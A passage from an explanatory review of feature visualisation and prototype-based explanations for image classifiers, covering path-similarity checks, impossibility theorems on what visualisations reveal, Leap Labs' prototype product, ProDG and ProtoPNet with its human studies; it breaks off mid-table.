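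The photographs that activate a unit most strongly pass this test automatically, because they are photographs. Path similarity can show that an image activates the network in a normal way, but not which part of the image matters.

It is less clear whether a good synthesised image must pass the check. Suppose most gown photographs show a lawn that the gown logit ignores. A good synthesised image would leave out the lawn, so the units that detect grass would stay inactive and its similarity to the photographs would fall. The image could therefore score lower because it isolates the right feature. This could explain a moderately low score, but hardly one near 0 in layers that detect parts of gowns.

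### Reruns and related evidence from newer models

The 2017 recipe also did badly on a second network. Tagade and Rumbelow used it on ResNet-18 for the classes "mosquito net", "Alaskan malamute" and "flute". The images had average path similarities of 0.33, 0.22 and 0.31 to their classes, lower than the 0.41 average for photographs of different classes. These are only three examples, and Tagade and Rumbelow were presenting a rival method that they had tuned to score well on path similarity.

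*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the check with Pearson correlation and again found that conventional visualisations did poorly. Its own method starts from a photograph **x**₀ instead of noise and maximises

*a*(**x**) − *λ*‖*A*(**x**) − *A*(**x**₀)‖

where *A* lists the activations in one layer, usually an early one. The second term keeps the new image's activations close to those of the photograph. With a moderate *λ*, the resulting images correlated better with photographs of the target class than those photographs did with each other.

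An image can get such a score by being closer to the average activations than photographs usually are, which doesn't make it more natural than a photograph. For example, suppose every photograph's activations are a shared pattern plus an equally strong individual part. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5, but the shared pattern alone has a correlation of 0.71 with each of them. The method also has an advantage on this test because it explicitly optimises for activations like a photograph's.

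*Feature Accentuation* gives an example of how such an image can mislead. The method can add features of a school bus to a photograph of an iguana, even though "school bus" is among the classes that the photograph suppresses most. A viewer might conclude that the network had detected bus-like features in the iguana. The method therefore adds a heat map to hide the areas that didn't contribute to the original activation.

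The paper's test with people was less convincing. Participants chose which of two photographs strongly activated a feature. They were right 58.4% of the time when shown accentuated images as explanations, 55.9% when shown top photographs and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage (*p* = 0.021), but the 2.5-point lead over top photographs is smaller than each score's reported standard error of about 5 points.

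Work on newer methods has mostly relied on other tests. Görgün and colleagues mapped the activations in the last hidden layer for five dog breeds. Images made with the 2017 recipe all landed on one point away from the photographs, while those made with VITAL fell in the middle of the correct breeds. DeepInversion's images also landed in the correct groups, even though people could hardly recognise a dog in them. But this test covers only one late layer, and the original check found the most similarity in late layers. VITAL might also do well in earlier layers, because it imitates the spread of each channel's activations in photographs. It could still fail there, because it ignores where in the picture those activations occur, which affects the Spearman comparison.

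Recent models still respond strongly to images that don't resemble the class they are matched to. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) report in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* that changing less than 1% of the values in a blank white picture was enough to make CLIP match it to a chosen ImageNet class. The chosen class ranked first out of 1,000 in 94% of cases for CLIP and 86% for DINOv3. When they gradually blended such a picture with a real photograph of the class, the match often became much worse before it recovered. They infer that the two kinds of picture reach a high score in different ways. This agrees with the result for InceptionV1, but they tested the models' final output and didn't constrain the pictures to look natural.

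A model of the brain gave a similar result. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimised an image to increase the model's predicted response in a brain region that responds to faces. The predicted response was about four times that for a portrait photograph. The paper notes that this doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

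### What a maximum and a minimum reveal

Better optimisation might one day produce images that pass the check, so Geirhos and colleagues asked what a user could learn from a perfect visualisation. They treat a unit as a function *f* that maps an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 to an activation between 0 and 1. The visualisation gives the user the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activations, *f*_max and *f*_min. The user then has to predict *f*(**x**) for a new image **x**.

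If the user always guesses the midpoint, (*f*_max + *f*_min)/2, the error is never more than half the range. By the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error for an unknown unit, because for any rule and any visualisation, some unit has exactly that visualisation and makes the rule wrong by at least half the range on some image.

A unit with a single input *x* between 0 and 1 is enough to show why. Let *x* be the share of a face that is visible, and consider two units:

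late unit: *f*(*x*) = *x*/9 up to *x* = 0.9, then 9*x* − 8
early unit: *f*(*x*) = 9*x* up to *x* = 0.1, then (*x* + 8)/9

| Share of face visible | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late unit | 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Early unit | 0 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1 |

The activation of both units always increases as more of a face is shown, from 0 with no face to 1 with a whole face. Their visualisations are identical, but for half a face one unit is almost inactive and the other almost fully active. A user who guesses an activation of 0.5 for half a face is wrong by 0.44 for both units, and any other guess is further off for one of them.

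The published proof uses a slightly more extreme pair of functions. One stays at 0 until *x* = 0.5 and then rises to 1, while the other reaches 1 at *x* = 0.5 and stays there. At the midpoint they differ by the full range, so any guess is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A second theorem establishes that the user can't even tell whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

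Knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network doesn't help, because a large enough network can compute any function made of straight segments, including these four. Knowing that the network was trained doesn't help either, because Geirhos and colleagues construct training data for which each function in their pair is the best possible solution.

### Which units a user can predict

They repeated the analysis for users who know more about the unit:

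| What the user knows about the unit | Can the user predict its activation, even roughly? | Can the user tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| It is made of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only increases or only decreases | No | No |
| It is convex (it never curves downwards) | No | No |
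| It changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) and has several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine and has one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A "no" means there is no guarantee, although a user may still guess correctly for a particular unit. The two exceptions at the bottom hold because two points determine a straight line and a constant function has only one value, but neither kind of function describes a unit that takes a photograph as input.

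The rate matters because a function that changes slowly can't vary much between two known points. In the example with the face, the activation rises by 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1. If its slope can never exceed 1, the activation must follow a straight line, so the user knows its value at every point between. If the limit is 1.2, the activation for half a face must be between 0.4 and 0.6. If the limit is 2, it can be anything from 0 to 1. Ordinary image classifiers have high rates, as adversarial examples show. Networks trained to resist such examples should be easier to predict, which fits Zimmermann and colleagues' better results with synthesised images from one such ResNet-50.

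The "no" for affine units with several inputs is more surprising, and it matters for spurious correlations. Suppose one unit computes 0.9 × face + 0.1 × gown and another computes 0.1 × face + 0.9 × gown, where each input is between 0 and 1. Both units are most active when the face and the gown are fully present and least active when both are absent, so their visualisations are again identical. But for a person in ordinary clothes, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. A face in a synthesised image therefore doesn't show whether the unit depends mostly on faces or hardly at all.

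Limiting the length of the input vector instead, as Erhan and colleagues did in 2009, can remove this ambiguity. The best input for the first unit then has nine times as much face as gown, and the best input for the second has the reverse. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that such constraints could make affine units predictable. But a deep unit isn't affine, so its best image might not show the weights it uses on other inputs.

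### How much a worst-case result matters

The theorems show that misleading units can exist, but not that training often produces them. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they acknowledge that how often real training produces them is an open problem.

Tagade and Rumbelow reply that test sets provide no guarantee either, since two models can give the same answers on every test image and still differ on the next one. They therefore see visualisation as a practical complement to test scores. This is a fair answer to anyone who would reject visualisation just because it lacks a proof.

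Still, unlike a single synthesised image, a test set can be used to estimate a classifier's error rate. If a classifier is right on 90% of 1,000 randomly chosen photographs, its accuracy on all photographs from the same source is probably between 88% and 92%. Neither method gives a guarantee when the photographs come from a different source, which is when Tagade and Rumbelow want to use visualisation. The case for visualisation therefore depends on how often its predictions turn out to be right.

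Participants in Borowski and colleagues' study did far better than chance with synthesised images. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because people's habits of interpretation may happen to suit the units they were shown, and would fail on other units with the same visualisations. But the study's questions concerned only the two ends of a unit's activation range. The near-chance scores on Zimmermann and colleagues' harder questions are roughly what one would expect if knowing the ends helps little in predicting the middle.

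More examples help only if they cover that middle. The impossibility argument also applies when a user sees the five or ten highest peaks, because two units can share those peaks and still differ on nearby inputs. *Probing the Probes* cites Fong and Vedaldi's earlier advice to show images from several levels of activation. One picture with half a face, labelled with its activation, would be enough to tell the late and early units apart.

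### Exploring rather than confirming

On their conference poster, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to generate hypotheses but advise against using it to confirm them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025) similarly argues that the method gives people observations they can interpret but no way to check whether what they observe drives the model's behaviour.

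Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers to run the path similarity check on every new visualisation method and to show real images alongside synthesised ones, though they don't consider real images a complete safeguard. They advise outside auditors not to rely on visualisations at all, because whoever controls a model can alter what its visualisations show.

In the longer term, Geirhos and colleagues propose building networks whose units are simple enough to predict. As a first test, they took 84 units of InceptionV1 for which Zimmermann and colleagues had measured how well people could predict activations. Starting from photographs that strongly activated each unit, they ran the optimisation and recorded how sharply the gradient changed direction between steps. Units whose gradient changed direction less at the start were somewhat easier for people to predict (the correlation between direction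 change and human scores was −0.36). How far the whole optimisation path deviated from a straight line showed no relation to human scores (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and the first correlation leaves most of the differences between units unexplained.

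## Leap Labs' class prototypes and entanglement reports

Leap Labs, a for-profit company that launched in 2023, tried to turn feature visualisation into a product. In its launch statement, it promised a "universal interpretability engine" that would take a customer's model, ideally with some of its training data, and produce explanations that people can read. The company expected governments and businesses to start auditing powerful models, and wanted those audits to use its tools. It also committed to methods that give the same result whatever random numbers they start from, and to justifying every setting theoretically rather than adjusting it until the output looks sensible.

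The product's core was Prototype Generation, which synthesises an image for each class. Tagade and Rumbelow, who worked at the company, designed it to pass the path similarity check that the 2017 method had failed.

### How the method makes a prototype

Tagade and Rumbelow start from random pixel values and optimise in two stages. The first stage minimises a "probability variance loss", which pushes the network towards giving every class the same probability (0.1% each for ImageNet's 1,000 classes). They give no formula, but the name suggests an ordinary variance. In the toy classifier, the photograph of someone wearing a mortarboard gave probabilities of 25.9%, 70.5% and 3.5%, which have a variance of about 0.078, whereas three equal probabilities would have a variance of 0. Random noise may already favour some classes, so balancing the probabilities gives every prototype a neutral start.

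The main stage changes the balanced image to minimise

*L*(**x**) = −*z*ₖ(**x**) + *λ*HF(**x**)

where *z*ₖ is the logit of the chosen class, HF is a penalty on large differences between neighbouring pixels and *λ* is the weight of that penalty. Minimising the negative of the logit maximises the logit. Tagade and Rumbelow use Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each pixel value, with a learning rate of 0.05 and 512 steps. They adjust the pixels directly instead of the strengths of waves, because they found that optimising in Fourier coordinates made the images less representative of the class.

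Leap Labs also transforms the image at random during optimisation, by much larger amounts than Olah and colleagues did. It rescales the image by up to 30% instead of 5%, rotates it by up to 180 degrees instead of 5, and shifts it by up to half its width and height instead of a few pixels. The prototype therefore has to raise the logit even when it is upside down. This is harmless for a goldfish, but it is odd for a gown because people wearing gowns are nearly always upright. In the September 2023 documentation for its *Leap Interpretability Engine*, the company suggested switching the transformations off for models where position matters, such as those trained on brain scans.

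### How close the prototypes come to photographs

Under Tagade and Rumbelow's demanding definition, a prototype's activations should be closer to the class's average activations than any single photograph's are, in every layer. To test this, they generated prototypes for 11 random ImageNet classes from ResNet-18 and InceptionV1. For each class they averaged the activations of 100 photographs, then measured how similar that average was to the prototype, to each of the photographs, and to 100 photographs of other classes.

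They used two measures, the rank correlation from Geirhos and colleagues' check and the L1 distance. The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between activations, so it also depends on their size. Suppose the class average for three units is 3, 2 and 1. An image with activations of 30, 20 and 10 has a perfect rank correlation with that average but an L1 distance of 54, while an image with activations of 2, 3 and 1 has a rank correlation of only 0.5 but an L1 distance of 2.

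| | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation of prototypes | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Average rank correlation of photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average rank correlation of photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Layers where prototypes met the rank correlation criterion | 38 of 67 (57%) | 147 of 224 (66%) |
| Layers where prototypes met the L1 criterion | 55 of 67 (82%) | 150 of 223 (67%) |

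The improvement over the 2017 method looks large. On the three ResNet-18 classes where the older images averaged 0.29, the new prototypes averaged 0.56. The lead over photographs is much less certain. It is only 0.04 on ResNet-18, where the reported spread of each average is 0.05 or 0.06, and the prototypes fall short of the definition in over a third of each network's layers. A safer conclusion is that the prototypes are about as close to the class average as ordinary photographs are.

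Tagade and Rumbelow changed several parts of the recipe without testing each change separately, so it is unclear which one helped. They blame the Fourier coordinates for the older method's poor scores. But MACO also uses Fourier coordinates, and its images came closer to photographs than those of the 2017 recipe, so the rougher transformations may have mattered more.

They also chose those transformations using the same measure they later reported. They tried 125 combinations, with five options each for scale, rotation and shift. For each combination, they generated a goldfish prototype from ResNet-18 and compared it with the average activations of 100 goldfish photographs. The best combination scored 0.564 and the fifth-best 0.560, so the choice among the top five was almost arbitrary. One of those five rotated the picture by up to 60 degrees and shifted it by only a tenth of its width and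 height.

This gave the new method an advantage over the 2017 recipe, whose transformations nobody had tuned for path similarity. It doesn't invalidate the result, because goldfish was not one of the 11 test classes and the method also did well on InceptionV1. A fairer comparison would tune both methods on goldfish and test them on the other classes.

The method is also less independent of data than claimed, because Tagade and Rumbelow needed photographs to tune its settings. Once the settings are fixed, a developer can generate a prototype without any photographs. But a hospital with an X-ray classifier would have to compare the prototypes with real X-rays to tell whether settings tuned on goldfish still worked.

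### Predicting mistakes on gowns and mortarboards

Tagade and Rumbelow then tested whether prototypes could predict a classifier's mistakes. ResNet-18's prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, while the face in its "mortarboard" prototype was much fainter. They predicted that the network would recognise gowns less often on darker-skinned people, and that it would mistake mortarboards for gowns if a face was visible. They collected test photographs from the web and made sure that none of the mortarboard photographs with faces also showed a gown.

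| Photographs | Correct | Average probability of "academic gown" | Average probability of "mortarboard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowns on lighter-skinned people | 72.5% | 0.62 | – |
| Gowns on darker-skinned people | 60% | 0.54 | – |
| Mortarboards without a face | 92.3% | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Mortarboards with a face | 70.5% | 0.25 | 0.67 |

Both differences went in the predicted direction, but the one for skin tone could easily be due to chance. Tagade and Rumbelow collected 50 photographs for each group. With samples of that size, a gap of at least 12.5 points would appear about one time in five even if the network recognised gowns equally well on everyone (*p* ≈ 0.19). The data are compatible with a gap between 31 points in favour of lighter-skinned people and 6 points in favour of darker-skinned people. Tagade and Rumbelow would have needed about 225 photographs per group to have an 80% chance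 of detecting a true gap of 12.5 points.

The reported accuracy of 72.5% doesn't fit a sample of 50 photographs either, because 36 correct answers give 72% and 37 give 74%. It would fit 29 out of 40, which suggests that some photographs weren't counted. With 40 in each group, the result would be slightly weaker still (*p* ≈ 0.24).

The network may still be biased. Tagade and Rumbelow looked through ImageNet's training pictures and found that lighter-skinned people were over-represented, although they give no counts. The prototype may well have pointed to a real problem that the test was too small to confirm.

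The mortarboard result is stronger, though they don't report how many photographs they used. With 50 in each group, a gap of almost 22 points would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But the percentages can't come from exactly 50 photographs here either. The smallest groups that fit them are 13 photographs without a face and 44 with one. With groups that small, such a gap would occur by chance more than 10% of the time.

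Even a real difference between the two sets of photographs might not be due to the face. Caps without faces are often lying on a table or shown against a plain background, while caps with faces are on someone's head, with hair, shoulders and perhaps a graduation crowd in view. The probabilities may reflect such differences. In the photographs with faces, the average probability of "academic gown" was 0.20 higher but that of "mortarboard" was only 0.10 lower, so the other half of the increase came from the remaining 998 classes. Covering or replacing only the face in each photograph would separate its effect from that of the surroundings.

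It is also unclear how much the prototypes contributed to the predictions. Photographs of gowns usually show a person, and many datasets contain more light-skinned people, so someone who had never seen the prototypes might still guess that a gown classifier relies on wearers or works less well on darker-skinned people. To test this, a comparison group could have made predictions from the class names alone. The skin tone prediction came from a single image, and generating twenty from different starting points would show whether the face is consistently light-skinned.

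Tagade and Rumbelow propose retraining the network on more varied pictures of gowns, but didn't try it. They also acknowledge that they can't prove prototypes will be useful for other models. A later competition tested the method on faults that the organisers had planted.

### What the software reports

The company sold this approach as a Python package, documented on the page for Leap Labs' *Leap Interpretability Engine*. A user needs a key from the company and an image classifier that returns logits. The package then produces up to three kinds of result:

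- A prototype for each class the user names. In the documentation's example, a prototype for "malignant" might reveal that a cancer classifier relies on laboratory markings on the slides instead of the cells.
- Entanglements, which are the other classes that share features with the prototype.
- Feature isolations, which mark the part of an image that contributes to a particular class. The image can be a prototype, in which case the isolation is meant to show what two entangled classes share, or it can be a photograph, in which case the result resembles a heat map.

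*ML Interpretability*, a video sponsored by Leap Labs, demonstrates these with a food classifier. The video describes entanglement between ice cream and frozen yogurt as expected, because they look alike, whereas entanglement between cheesecake and dogs would be a warning sign. In one photograph that the classifier labels "frozen yogurt" with 98% probability, similar parts of the picture contribute to both "frozen yogurt" and "ice cream".

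Neither the paper nor the documentation gives a formula for entanglement. The final version of the package is available only as compiled files, so users can't easily read the calculation from the code. The toy classifier shows why the formula matters. Suppose its gown prototype produces activations of 3 for cloth, 2 for face and 1 for cap, while its mortarboard prototype produces 4 for cap and nothing else. The class scores (all invented) are then:

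| Class | Score for the gown prototype | Score for the mortarboard prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Academic gown | 7 | 2 |
| Mortarboard | 2 | 8 |
| Flute | 1 | 0 |

An image that activated none of the units would score 0 for every class, so the gown prototype raises the mortarboard's score by 2 and the flute's by 1. By this measure, gowns are more entangled with mortarboards than with flutes. If the package used probabilities, both entanglements would look negligible, at 0.7% and 0.2%. A developer could also compare the classes' weights directly instead of using prototypes. This would reverse the order, because the cosine similarity between the gown's weights and the flute's is 0.53, while that between the gown's and the mortarboard's is 0.27.

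The example also shows how an entanglement report could mislead a developer. Gowns and mortarboards share the cap, so feature isolation on the gown prototype should highlight the cap. But this classifier confuses the two classes because of the face, which raises only the gown's score. Tagade and Rumbelow likewise based their mortarboard prediction on a difference between two prototypes rather than a shared feature. In the toy classifier, the entanglement between gowns and flutes is a better clue because they have no obvious visual feature in common. Isolating what they share would highlight the face, even though the classifier is unlikely to mistake a gown for a flute.

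Leap Labs offers no data to support its claim that unexpected entanglement predicts misclassifications. One could test it by ranking pairs of classes by entanglement and counting how often the classifier confuses each pair on new photographs. If the cosine similarity between each pair's class weights predicted these confusions equally well, the prototypes would be unnecessary for predicting them.

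The package's default settings also differ from the published method:

| Setting | Paper | Package, September 2023 | Package, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced starting image | Yes | No | No |
| Learning rate | 0.05 | 0.005 | Chosen automatically |
| Steps | 512 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Weight of the high-frequency penalty | Not stated | 1 | 0 |

The path similarity results therefore don't necessarily apply to what a customer would have seen. Leap Labs tells users to raise the high-frequency penalty if a prototype is noisy and lower it if it is blurry, and compares this to focusing a microscope. The advice is practical, but the company had rejected this kind of tuning by eye in its launch statement. The final version came only slightly closer to meeting the company's other principle, that results should be consistent regardless of the random start. By default, it begins from a fixed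 image and random seed, which makes results repeatable but doesn't show that a different start would lead to the same prototype.

### The company turns to scientific discovery

Piwheels' *leap-ie* lists 40 releases of the package between 7 September 2023 and 4 June 2024, five of which were later withdrawn. The June 2024 version was still the latest in October 2026.

By then the company was using interpretability to find patterns in scientific data, which had been a secondary aim from the start. Tagade and Rumbelow had argued in 2023 that if a model learns a task people can't do, interpretability could reveal patterns that people had missed. On the forum LessWrong, jessica mary, the user who had announced the company, later described faster scientific discovery as the real promise of AI. *Benchmarking the Discovery Engine* (Foxabbott, Tagade and colleagues, 2025), to which Rumbelow also contributed,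 presented an automated system for this purpose. In *The Discovery Engine*, its description of the system, the company claims that it needs only hundreds of samples.

Leap Labs' current product, Disco, takes a table of data and a column to predict. Its documentation lists images as unsupported. A pattern it reports might be that an outcome is more common among people aged 45 to 65 in certain regions. Each pattern comes with the number of rows that match it and a *p*-value adjusted for the number of patterns tested, information the gown study lacked.

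### ProDG: prototypes from a frozen classifier and an image generator

Other researchers have continued to work on prototypes that need no dataset. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz et al., 2026) uses the image generator FLUX.1-schnell to create prototypes for a classifier without changing the classifier's weights. Each prototype represents a channel in the classifier's last feature layer instead of a whole class. *ProDG* explains a prediction by showing the prototypes for the channels that contributed most to it.

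Since a channel may respond to several things, they rotate the layer's axes before drawing anything. They want each new channel to be the only active one wherever its feature appears, and measure this by its purity:

purity of channel *c* = *Z*_c / ‖**Z**‖

Here **Z** is the vector of all the rotated channels' activations at the position where channel *c* is most active. For example, suppose there are two channels, with activations of 3 and 4. The vector has length 5, so the second channel's purity is 4/5 = 0.8. Rotating one axis to point along (0.6, 0.8) changes the activations to 5 and 0, so the first new channel has a purity of 1.

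The classifier's answers stay the same because Borycki and colleagues rotate the class weights too. If a class has weights of 1 and 2, its score before the rotation is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. After the rotation, its weights are 2.2 and 0.4, and its score is 2.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 11. A ResNet-50 therefore keeps its 80.8% accuracy on ImageNet, while InfoDisent, an earlier prototype method, lowers it to 67.8%.

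A random rotation would preserve the classifier's scores just as well, so the guarantee of faithfulness that Borycki and colleagues describe covers how the scores are calculated but not whether the pictures explain that calculation. A rotation also doesn't add channels, so it can't give every feature its own channel if the layer represents more features than it has channels.

To find the pictures, the method first uses FLUX to generate an image for each class name. It assigns each channel the name whose image has the highest purity for that channel. To increase purity, it then alternates between adjusting the rotation and adjusting the numerical form of the prompts. One penalty keeps the prompts close to the original class names, and another discourages similar pictures for the same channel. The process takes 15,000 steps, and only the rotation changes in the first 1,500.

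For a given photograph, the importance of a channel to class *k* is

importance = *W*ₖ_c × max(0, average of *Z*_c over the photograph)

where *W*ₖ_c is the rotated weight of the channel for that class. This could also provide the explicit measure of entanglement that Leap Labs never published. If the same channel had high importance for both "academic gown" and "mortarboard", its pictures should show what the classes share. Borycki and colleagues don't use it this way.

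In the ProDG user study, participants saw a photograph and two sets of ProDG pictures, one started from the names of strongly activated classes and the other from random class names. On ImageNet, they chose the first set as the better match 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. EPIC and InfoDisent, which take their prototypes from real images, reportedly scored 57% and 59%, but it is hard to see how these scores are comparable, because neither method starts from class names. The task was also easy to solve without understanding the classifier. If a photograph shows a tortoise, pictures started from the word "tortoise" will probably match it better than pictures started from "flute", whatever the optimisation added. Each participant judged only three ImageNet examples.

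When participants compared the three methods directly, ProDG had the best average rank (1.85), followed by InfoDisent (1.95) and EPIC (2.20). Borycki and colleagues call the small gap between ProDG and InfoDisent significant, but their description of the larger gap between ProDG and EPIC is unclear.

"Data-free" here means that the method doesn't need the classifier's own dataset, but it still needs the class names and a generator trained on many other pictures. As with other generative priors, the generator may therefore add details that the classifier doesn't use. Tagade and Rumbelow's method avoids this because it uses no generator, though its images look less like photographs. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may perform poorly on features it hasn't learned, and that specialised fields would need their own generators. Healthcare is one of those fields, and it is also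 their main example of a field where developers can't get the original data. Training a medical image generator would again require medical images.

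## Classifying birds by comparison with learned parts: ProtoPNet and its successors

Unlike ProDG and the other methods described so far, a part-prototype network compares an image with examples as part of the classification itself. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the model that most later work builds on. They wanted it to reason like a birdwatcher who recognises a sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of a typical sparrow.

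### From a photograph to a score

ProtoPNet classifies a photograph in five steps:

1. A convolutional network, such as a ResNet, turns the photograph into a feature map with 7 by 7 positions. Each position holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers describing one area of the picture, called a patch.
2. The prototype layer computes the squared distance between every patch and every part prototype, which is a vector of the same length.
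3. It converts each distance into a similarity score.
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest score among the 49 patches.
5. The last layer multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up to get a logit for each class, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

The conversion in the third step is

similarity = log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + *ε*))

where *d*² is the squared distance and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If *ε* is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.21, and the score approaches zero as the distance grows.

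As an invented example, take vectors of only two numbers, a feature map with four patches and a prototype for a woodpecker's head at (0.8, 0.2):

| Patch | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 | 3.93 |
| (0.3, 0.6) | 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.41 | 1.23 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.7² + 0.1² = 0.50 | 1.10 |
| (0.5, 0.9) | 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 | 1.00 |

The woodpecker's head prototype scores 3.93 on this photograph. Suppose its wing prototype scores 2.47, and a sparrow's head and wing prototypes score 1.20 and 1.90. If each prototype counts only towards its own species, with a weight of 1, the woodpecker gets 3.93 + 2.47 = 6.40 and the sparrow gets 1.20 + 1.90 = 3.10. With just these two classes, the probability of "woodpecker" is about 96%.

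A user can follow this calculation because ProtoPNet displays, for each prototype, a patch from a training photograph, the matching area of the new photograph, the similarity and the weight. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity score of 6.499 with a head prototype of its species and 4.392 with a wing prototype.

### How the network learns its prototypes

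Chen and colleagues gave each class ten prototypes and trained the network in three stages. The first stage adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together to minimise

classification error + *λ*₁Clst + *λ*₂Sep

The clustering loss, Clst, takes the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training photograph and any prototype of its own class, and averages this over all photographs. The separation loss, Sep, does the same with prototypes of other classes and negates the result. Suppose the smallest squared distance for a woodpecker photograph is 0.02 to a woodpecker prototype and 0.30 to a sparrow prototype. The photograph then contributes 0.02 to Clst and −0.30 to Sep. Training lowers both losses, which pulls patches towards their own class's prototypes and pushes them away from those of other classes. During this stage, the last layer's weights stay fixed at 1 for a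 class's own prototypes and −0.5 for the rest.

At this point a prototype is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any picture. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training photographs of its class. The patch that produced this vector can then serve as a picture of the prototype.

The third stage adjusts the last layer's weights and penalises those that connect a class to other classes' prototypes, which drives most of them towards zero. Chen and colleagues added this penalty so that the model would not identify a bird mainly by ruling out other species.

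Projection moves the prototypes, so it could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, projection lowers the correct class's logit, or raises any other class's logit, by at most *m* log((1 + *δ*)(2 − *δ*)), where *m* is the number of prototypes per class and *δ*, between 0 and 1, limits how far the prototypes move. The product inside the logarithm is always greater than 2, so with ten prototypes per class the bound is at least 6.93. The theorem therefore guarantees an unchanged prediction only if the top two logits are at least 13.9 apart. Evidence that projection does little harm has to come mostly from measured accuracy.

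### Accuracy on birds and cars

The main test used Caltech-UCSD Birds, a dataset of 200 species with about 60 photographs each. Chen and colleagues cropped the photographs to the bird and compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks trained on the same pictures:

| Convolutional network | ProtoPNet | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
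| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

ProtoPNet was more accurate than the ordinary versions of the two VGG networks and up to 3.5 points less accurate than the others. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but left a user with thirty prototypes per species to look at. On uncropped photographs, three single ProtoPNets scored between 72.7% and 75.7% and their combination scored 80.8%, while the best competing model reached 86.5%. On a dataset of 196 car models, ProtoPNet stayed within 3 points of the ordinary networks, and a combination of three reached 91.4%.

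So the design reduces accuracy only slightly. Chen and colleagues used examples to support the claim that people can understand it, and left others to test that claim on people.

### What people made of the explanations

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first human study of ProtoPNet, with 50 online participants for each test. They used bird photographs and hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

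In one test, participants saw a single prediction with its prototypes and matching patches, and judged whether it was correct. They accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, since an explanation makes people inclined to believe the answer. ProtoPNet still had the largest gap between the two acceptance rates, and so did best by that measure, of the four methods they compared. Its gap was 19.6 points, compared with 5.2 for Grad-CAM heat maps.

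In the main test, participants saw explanations for four candidate species and chose the one they thought was correct. They were right 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 71.2% with Grad-CAM, and 33.8% with ProtoTree, which arranges part prototypes in a decision tree. Guessing would give 25%. The ProtoPNet test covered only photographs that the network had classified correctly, so it doesn't show whether people could find the right species when the network was wrong. With Grad-CAM, participants' accuracy fell to 26.4% on photographs that the network had misclassified.

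Participants also rated how similar each patch looked to its prototype. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, neither significant. The reported *p*-values are consistent with only about ten data points, so the ProtoPNet result is weak evidence of a mismatch.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study hid ProtoPNet's similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, although the network compares the photograph with all of them. This is true, and users of the real system would see more. But participants who saw the scores and weights could pick the right answer by adding up numbers, so their answers would not show whether they understood the pictures.

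People still wanted the explanations. On average, they said they would switch to a model without them only if it were 6.2 points more accurate in a low-risk setting, or 10.9 points more accurate in a high-risk one. Both margins are far larger than the accuracy ProtoPNet loses on birds, but this preference is hard to justify when the explanations make over half of the wrong answers convincing.

### Patches that look alike only to the network

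One possible reason for these results is that the network's measure of similarity differs from human judgement. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that the network can match image parts that look different to people and fail to match parts that look alike.

Small changes to a photograph can make ProtoPNet match patches that look nothing alike. Researchers started with a photograph in which a head prototype matched the bird's head, then changed pixel values by at most 8 on a scale of 255 to raise the prototype's similarity to another part of the image. In one example, the prototype then matched the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had given the head. The network still named the right species, so only the explanation had changed. In a larger test on 200 photographs, the researchers could move the match for at least one of the five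 best-matching prototypes in 99.5% of cases with a ResNet-18 and 93.0% with a ResNet-34. Training the networks to resist such changes cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also lowered their accuracy on birds by about 20 percentage points.

Such changes have to be designed, but the second experiment used one that can happen by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression, which people can barely see, to the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and left those of the other 100 unchanged, as might happen if the pictures came from two sources.

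| Convolutional network | Test photographs compressed like the training set | Uncompressed test photographs |
|---|---|---|
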